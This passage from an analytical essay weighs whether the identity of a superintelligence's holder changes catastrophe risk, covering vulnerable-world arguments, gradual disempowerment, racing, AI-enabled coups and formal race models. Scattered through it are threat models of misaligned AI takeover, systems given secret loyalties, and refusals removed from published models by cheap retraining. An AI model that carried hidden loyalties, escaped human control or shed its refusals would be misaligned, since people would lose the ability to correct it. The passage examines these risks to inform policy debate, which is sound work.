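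Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to help design and release a pandemic virus. He thinks an aligned system's refusal to help would be unstable, because armies, some companies and many open-source developers will want systems that don't refuse, and people can remove refusals from a model that someone else has published. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found in 2023 that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

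This view is based on the claim that a deep enough understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, and Nielsen doubts that people can have one use without the other. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making a fire-safe match. Societies control fire by changing the match's surroundings, with building codes, alarms, materials and fire brigades. According to an estimate he quotes, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fire.

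So a careful company can take responsibility for its own system, but not for those that other people build after its success shows them what is possible. This supports premise 1, because other people's intentions are not the company's, and premise 2, because no single company can stop others from following. Nielsen adds that the company's care may make things worse. Safety researchers helped develop human feedback training, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that popularity helped set off the race towards superintelligence. The same worry would apply to any safety work that makes dangerous technology easier to sell.

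Nielsen builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, the world has no reliable way to solve collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another forum summary, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be more than a billion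 people, but this would not be a species-level outcome if the survivors recovered.

Bostrom describes four ways a world could be vulnerable. In Type-1, a means of mass destruction is so cheap and simple that a small group can use it, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home. In Type-2a, powerful states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the harm adds up to devastation, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology has a hidden danger that causes the devastation by accident.

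The superintelligence MIRI describes would be close to Type-0, because its builders would not expect what it did. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a smaller example of such a surprise. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen's greatest worry about superintelligence, however, is an extreme form of Type-1, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap, easy to follow and able to end humanity. It might be an engineered organism, or something nobody has thought of yet.

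One holder's conduct affects the total risk of catastrophe much less when it has many rivals than when it has few. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is then about 0.9% a year with nine holders and 63% with a thousand. If one of the thousand becomes perfectly safe, the total is still 63%. Even if every holder halved its own risk, the total would be 39%.

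AI capabilities now spread to new holders much faster than the atomic bomb did. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and was the only holder for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

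The lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It also warns that standard tests run models in a simpler set-up than the coding tools they train with. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's May figure, the lag would be nearer eight months, still about a sixth of the Soviet lag.

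The comparison with the bomb is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union had to build its own bomb, whereas open-weight models are available because their developers choose to publish them, and a developer or its government could decide otherwise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Second, even if another holder appears quickly, many more need not follow. Fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, and Nielsen attributes this partly to their control of fissile material. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the large stock of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. Running a published model takes far fewer chips, so this bottleneck gives much less protection once a developer has published.

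Nielsen considers what he calls the best sceptical response, that people will defend themselves by other means. With help from AI, governments can control the equipment for making viruses, require suppliers to screen DNA orders and use the police against the few who want a catastrophe. Humanity has usually let inventors go ahead and dealt with problems as they appeared, and this has worked for thousands of technologies. Some defences may also be cheaper than they sound. Nielsen cites the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, so a rich society that was frightened enough could protect its buildings against germs. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is really moving towards a world of easy mass destruction, and describes the dangers of relying too heavily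 on government to protect against it.

Nielsen's answer is mostly about speed. New defences often depend on a whole society changing its habits and rules, which takes years, while a superintelligence might uncover new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do now. Defence can also be much harder than attack, just as a fire is harder to put out than to start. He largely agrees with Hanson about the dangers of government, because screening and policing require surveillance, which gives power to those who carry it out. He hopes for methods that protect everyone by design, such as screening DNA orders while they stay encrypted, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

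A single organisation with an aligned superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else, and stop others from building their own. Only this arrangement would avoid the problem of many holders altogether. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued to Nielsen that if one system is going to end up dominant, then aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market already supplies it well. His essay describes such an organisation as having totalitarian dominance, and anyone who preferred that outcome would need to care a great deal about who ran the organisation.

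The weak point of this argument is its assumption that recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks they very likely do, but he mentions an acquaintance he greatly respects who thinks it extremely unlikely, and admits that neither can prove it. His argument gives good grounds for thinking that one careful holder would not be enough, but much weaker grounds for thinking that catastrophe is highly probable. On its own, it may not establish much more than the weak claim.

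### Competition would hand power to AI anyway

Even aligned systems and good defences might leave people without power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without AI systems conspiring to seize power. People would hand over one task after another because AI did each one better or more cheaply, until they could no longer influence how the world was run.

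Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a less obvious reason matters more, which is that economies and states need people in order to function. Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit, and she can pay because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century.

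If AI did the work, wages would disappear, businesses would have less reason to make what people want, and strikes would threaten nobody. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which helped persuade them to provide schools and extend the vote. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens much less. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. Ideas that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit.

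Competition drives the process. Suppose one insurance company has a person check every claim, while its rival lets an AI system settle claims in seconds. The first company will probably lose customers until it drops the checks. Its directors may think the checks are important, but the shareholders can replace them with directors who don't. Nobody is malicious or careless, and the AI does exactly what the company wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in government and the arts as well as in business. They also expect it to reinforce itself, as people stop training for work they think a machine will soon do.

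People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by passing laws to protect jobs. But the companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have almost no say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. The first would be a species-level outcome if it were permanent, and the second could end in extinction.

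This risk is purely structural. It satisfies premise 1 because the harm occurs without anyone intending it. It supports premise 2 in an unusual way, because a controller who refuses to hand over decisions soon stops being an important one. Replacing a reckless company with a careful one would achieve little if the careful one then had to choose between copying its rivals and going out of business.

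One objection is that institutions can keep people in charge. Humans own the companies, write the laws and supply the electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that these are important means of control, and they point out that people can keep control without approving every action. They can restrict what a system has permission to do, monitor it automatically and rehearse what to do when something goes wrong. A law requiring human checks at every insurer would remove the advantage of dropping those checks. Political rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil income, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil.

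Gradual change also gives people time to notice it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans slowly lose power. That assumption needs defending, because a society that saw its members losing influence might interrupt the progress.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the early signs could be misleading, since relative disempowerment might look like an economic boom. In one simplified model they present, wages rise as machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. By then, switching the systems off might be very disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*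 predicts that a superintelligent layer of government will displace the human one through routine success, as people refer more and more problems to whatever solves them best. The paper compares this with emergency powers, which have tended to expand and become normal whenever the conditions that limited them weakened.

Norway offers only limited reassurance, since Norwegians still do most of the work in their country and the state still needs them. No society has yet had to keep its institutions serving people whose labour it did not need, so neither side has a direct test to cite. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could make one. Their argument also supports a different restraint from MIRI's. If the harm comes from competitors handing decisions to AI, a rule that binds all of them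 could limit how much they hand over while still letting them use the technology. They would have to agree to the rule while people still have the power to enforce it.

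## The view that the outcome depends on who holds it

Any rule about how much people may hand over to AI needs someone to enforce it, and whoever can enforce it worldwide may be powerful enough to abuse that position. People who start from this worry think the most important fact about a superintelligence is who controls it.

People who hold this view argue that if a superintelligence does what its holder wants and gives the holder a decisive strategic advantage, the holder's aims will determine what happens to everyone else. The holder could let other people govern themselves or force them to obey. Nuclear weapons have rarely given anyone this kind of power, because a rival with its own weapons can retaliate. Few people would dispute this reasoning, but people disagree about whether the two conditions will hold and how much the likely holders differ.

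### Which country leads

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential geopolitical version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

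Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to create a gap of that size within a few years. He thinks the side that is ahead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find hidden submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop the rest.

Aschenbrenner's deeper worry is that nobody could ever remove a dictator who had superintelligence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots programmed to obey one person would do neither, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He says he prefers democracies partly because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a world where people can still disagree, experiment and correct their mistakes. This argument gives even someone who distrusts every government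 a good reason to care who holds superintelligence, because it favours whichever holder is easiest to overrule.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) comes to a similar conclusion. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to improve human health almost by its nature. He sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, since it can help either side in a conflict and is especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to key resources. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting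 version of democracy's strong position at the end of the Cold War, but he says this would be very difficult to achieve.

By September 2026 American politicians were making the argument more bluntly. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports that he said the United States was about six months ahead and China was setting no safety limits. He argued that if the American government shut down its industry, China would catch up in six months and then take a large lead, leaving Americans with no tools to defend themselves.

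Cruz had made a different argument in June, quoted in Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). He said the winning country's values "will suffuse AI", and that he would rather deal with the excesses of technology companies than with a communist government. On the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *Pivotal States*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl voiced a similar worry about Chinese models. This argument doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, because a country could spread its values through AI products used worldwide. That could do a lot of harm without being a catastrophe.

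President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, adding "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). This makes the president the entire safeguard, which lasts only until voters choose somebody weak or foolish. It also assumes that a president could stop AI. A few days earlier, El Destape reports, Trump had said there would always be something to stop a robot people didn't like. MIRI and Aguirre deny this about superintelligence, and their objection applies however strong and smart the president is.

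Cruz's preference is reasonable if the robots obey the country that built them. But it only compares two holders, and the risk might be far too high with either.

### What the case for racing assumes

Someone can believe that the holder matters without believing that their own country should hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct what else a supporter of racing has to believe, although they reject the conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They identify four assumptions:

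1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

These assumptions concern national self-interest. Someone who says that the United States should race for everyone's sake also has to show that its victory would be much better for the world. Even if a government has good reason to fear a rival's victory, people in other countries may have good reason to fear a victory by either side.

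Given the four assumptions, two rival powers face a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each gets 3 units of value if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers. Each power still has an incentive to race, because 1 is better than 0. They mention, but set aside, the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. That could push the payoff for mutual racing below 0, in which case a state would do better not to race if its rival was going to race regardless.

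The second assumption is also open to doubt. A very advanced system might overwhelm opponents who had only today's AI, but not opponents who were one step behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone could get far enough ahead. Rivals could steal the leader's model. People generally place AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would stop a determined state. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, so he wants American laboratories to tighten their security urgently.

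The more convincing the second assumption is, the more reason a rival has to attack before the leader finishes. Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks from AI. The others are takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of an aligned one, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and the gradual transfer of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of a misaligned takeover. So even a well-meaning holder of an obedient system might not get the outcome it wanted, and the conditional holds only if the holder's advantage is large enough to deal with the other risks.

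### Who gives the orders

If a democracy wins the race, some person or group in it still has to tell the system what to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try.

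Today even dictators rely on other people, and a government can fall if enough of its soldiers and civil servants refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack could remove this check. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, which an army might then adopt without knowing whom it served. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain influence until they were ready for a coup.

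The seizure of power might not look like a traditional coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three forms. Plotters might subvert the existing army, or a private group might build its own armed forces. An elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, in which case there might be no single day when the coup happened.

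Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would make it harder for anyone to act alone. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures don't depend on finding leaders of better character, because the same president is less dangerous when he or she needs other people's consent.

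These safeguards conflict with some of the other proposals. Aschenbrenner wants to guard the best systems closely, and Nielsen fears that too many people will have them, so sharing them would be hard to reconcile with either position. Limiting powerful AI to very few people could let one of them become a tyrant, but spreading it widely could help a fanatic attack people with a virus.

Critics of corporate power want people to ask who owns AI now, before any superintelligence exists. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the industry's promises about AGI make its present course harder to contest by making it look inevitable and essential to American dominance. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues in an essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop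 asking whether anyone should build it, and seem to concede that a small group of technologists should decide everyone's future. Companies do use the race with China to resist regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against rules on copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in that race.

Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, attacked Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, pointing to the conduct of the American president. These critics agree that it matters who holds the technology but dispute which holders are good. Their objections don't show that a superintelligence would obey a better owner. If MIRI is right, a public agency or a workers' cooperative would face the same technical problem as a private company. O'Sullivan's point is still relevant to premise 4, because a society that never asks whether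 to build a technology has no real chance to forgo it.

### What people inside AI companies value

A holder could also be dangerous without wanting power. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the moral beliefs of people at AI companies could put humanity at risk. His main concern is total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting every sentient being impartially. If AI systems could feel, and got more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, it might be right under this theory to give them nearly all resources. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%.

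Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the people he names endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vast happiness for AI. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in charge, and some employees thought this would deprive future AI systems of enormous wellbeing. Those employees might release systems capable of taking over and accept the risk of extinction. The harm comes from the decision to release the systems, so the danger doesn't depend on whether they obey anyone afterwards.

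Hendrycks has only weak evidence that many people would make this choice. He relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks about one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than people, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and being comfortable with an idea is very different from acting on it. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect senior staff at Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. These connections don't show what anyone would do in an emergency.

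Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee also gives this view some support. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told the committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He also mentioned the desire for money and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, which are probably much more common motives.

A commenter on the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* complained that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and argued that slave owners would have disliked them too. This is a fair objection to his ethics, but it doesn't refute his point about risk. Even if the theory were true, everyone else would want to know whether the people building a superintelligence were willing to risk human extinction.

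Hendrycks suggests that the government should block this influence once AI can do most of the research itself and companies depend less on these employees. That would move power from companies to a government, and heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to stage a coup.

### Two different questions

MIRI holds that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, while Aschenbrenner thinks it makes an enormous difference. They are mostly answering different questions. MIRI asks whether anyone could control such a system, while Aschenbrenner is more concerned with what happens to everyone else if somebody can.

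A small calculation shows how the two questions fit together. Let k be the chance that the system obeys its holder, and suppose that disaster is certain if it does not. Let T(c) be the chance that holder c would use an obedient system to impose a lasting tyranny. The chance of one disaster or the other is then

(1 − k) + k × T(c).

Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 60% for a dictator and 10% for a coalition of democracies.

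| Chance that the system obeys | Risk with the dictator | Risk with the coalition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 19% | 45 points |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 10% | 96% | 91% | 5 points |

Two people could agree about both governments and still disagree about whether it matters which one wins. Someone who expects alignment to succeed should care a great deal, while someone who agrees with MIRI should care very little. Even in the top row, the coalition's risk is 19%, which most people would find unacceptable. So the holder can make a very large difference while the floor claim remains true. The calculation assumes that the system is equally likely to obey either holder, which would be wrong if one of them were more careful or under less pressure.

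### Tegmark's reply to the democratic lead

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei's strategy. He calls the competition to build AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first to finish will probably release something that nobody controls. His view belongs somewhere near the bottom row of the table.

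Tegmark proposes instead to develop "tool AI" at full speed. These are systems that people can control and that help with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Developers would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before deploying AGI, and before developing any system that might be uncontrollable. Regulators already expect the yearly risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor to be below one in a million. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. He thinks tool AI would provide most of the benefits, which makes premise 4 easier to satisfy.

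The defenders' main answer, given in Aschenbrenner's essay a few months before Tegmark's appeared, is that a lead makes caution possible. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too unstable to replace that lead. Cold War agreements left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat could gain little by secretly building more, but with AI a few months of secret work might bring complete dominance. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Amodei gave a similar reason in September 2026, saying that a large democratic lead would provide "breathing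 room".

This answer depends on how long the lead is. If Cruz is right that the United States is six months ahead, a single six-month pause would use up all of it. The later deal could also fail, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference just as it was losing the power to enforce one, and it might prefer to attack while it still could.

Tegmark's plan has a similar weakness. Self-interest favours strict standards only if both governments believe that loss of control is likely, and a government that doubts it may prefer to race. CBS News reports that President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control", so China's leaders are at least aware of the idea. But China has rejected calls to slow down, which it sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

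### Tyranny and extinction

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the main question was whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter said Amodei estimates the chance of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Amodei may not believe the second estimate, but anyone who did would have a strong reason to take risks to stay ahead.

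The holder's identity matters most clearly for tyranny. This kind of tyranny needs a ruler who wants to dominate people and a system that obeys, so the holder's aims largely decide whether it happens. By contrast, very few people want human extinction. Even most murderous dictators do not, because they would die too. Only a very unusual holder would cause it deliberately, such as the doomsday cultist in Nielsen's example or someone who wanted AI to replace humanity. If a misaligned system caused it, the holder's political aims would matter only indirectly.

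The indirect effect could still matter. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to prefer that a democratic government hold the technology rather than a would-be tyrant.

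A worldwide tyranny would be a species-level outcome only if it were permanent. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could remove nearly every threat that has ended past dictatorships. Rulers would still grow old and their heirs might quarrel, although an obedient police force could serve the next ruler just as well. People under a tyranny would at least keep some chance of regaining their freedom.

How much risk of extinction a country should accept to prevent tyranny depends partly on how much worse extinction would be. Suppose that racing would cut the chance of lasting tyranny by 20 percentage points but raise the chance of extinction by 5. Racing would then be worthwhile only to someone who thought extinction was less than four times as bad as lasting tyranny. People who count the loss of all future generations may think it thousands of times worse, while those who believe that life under permanent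 surveillance and terror would hardly be worth living may think the two are almost equally bad.

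## The view that care, time and competition change the odds

How much a race adds to the chance of extinction depends partly on how carefully the winner can work. A developer that tests a model for two years should run a lower risk than one that releases the same model after two weeks, whatever its politics. This suggests a middle position, in which the controller changes the risk to some degree, mainly through the time and effort it puts into safety, which competition limits.

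Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a developer's version of this view. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also says the right choices can make the risks very small, which contradicts both the floor claim and the strong claim.

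In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that everything will go well if people do their jobs. He also thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

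### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much the risk might vary across five situations, each with less political will behind it than the one before. Plan A requires strong international cooperation, which allows ten years for safety work while AI capabilities grow slowly. In a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, such a decade follows a verified deal between the United States and China (described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years.

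In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months. It spends that time working on misalignment, then quickly hands further work to AI systems with improvised safeguards. In Plan D, safety work has little support even inside the company, and a small team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort, so the most useful thing left is to build political will.

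Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless thinks people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

These figures are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI in 2025, according to thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But events quickly test forecasts for a single year, and nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. Some other experts share his general view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one anonymous participant thought that catastrophe was quite likely if developers carried on as usual, and that much of the reduction in risk would come from slowing AI down and from rules that forced laboratories to adopt basic security.

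If Greenblatt is even roughly right, the strong claim is false, because the risk varies about tenfold. But most of that variation comes from the controller's circumstances rather than its character. The same company, with the same staff and values, could end up in Plan B or Plan D. His figures are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if a better company replaced a worse one and the rivalry stayed the same.

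The floor claim could hold even if his estimates are right. Spread evenly over ten years, a 7% risk is about 0.7% a year, roughly seven thousand times the limit that Tegmark cites for a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that taking every available safety measure does not by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. The risk must also be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it. Plan A does fairly well on revision, since a slow decade would give people many chances to notice a mistake and stop. Whether its risk is justified depends on the alternative. Someone might accept 7% if they thought that refusing Plan A would lead to Plan E, but not if they thought people could leave superintelligence alone.

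### How extra time helps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the value of time with a simple model from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. Safety research extends the range, and tests measure both. But a test that reveals danger is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may be unable to.

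Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI systems, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. If AI advances twice as fast, they have half as long. Competition also moves people and computing power from safety work to making systems more capable.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, which depends on advanced AI both as something to study and as a source of help. This objection is fair against a pause that begins long before such systems exist, but weaker against a slowdown at the frontier, where researchers would keep their existing systems and have more time to learn from them. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also take time, however good the latest model is.

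### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a small mathematical model to study how competition affects the care developers take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
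4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the gap in skill between the best possible team and the worst. If µ is much larger, dropping precautions gains little by comparison.

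Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster if it wins, which is ε/n. The two balance when

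s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose s = 0.2 and run an 80% risk.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

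In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and more capable teams take more care. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
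| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

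More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader who learns that a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know its own strength or its rivals' takes a moderate amount of care. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder trust, and that less enmity lowers the risk in all three cases.

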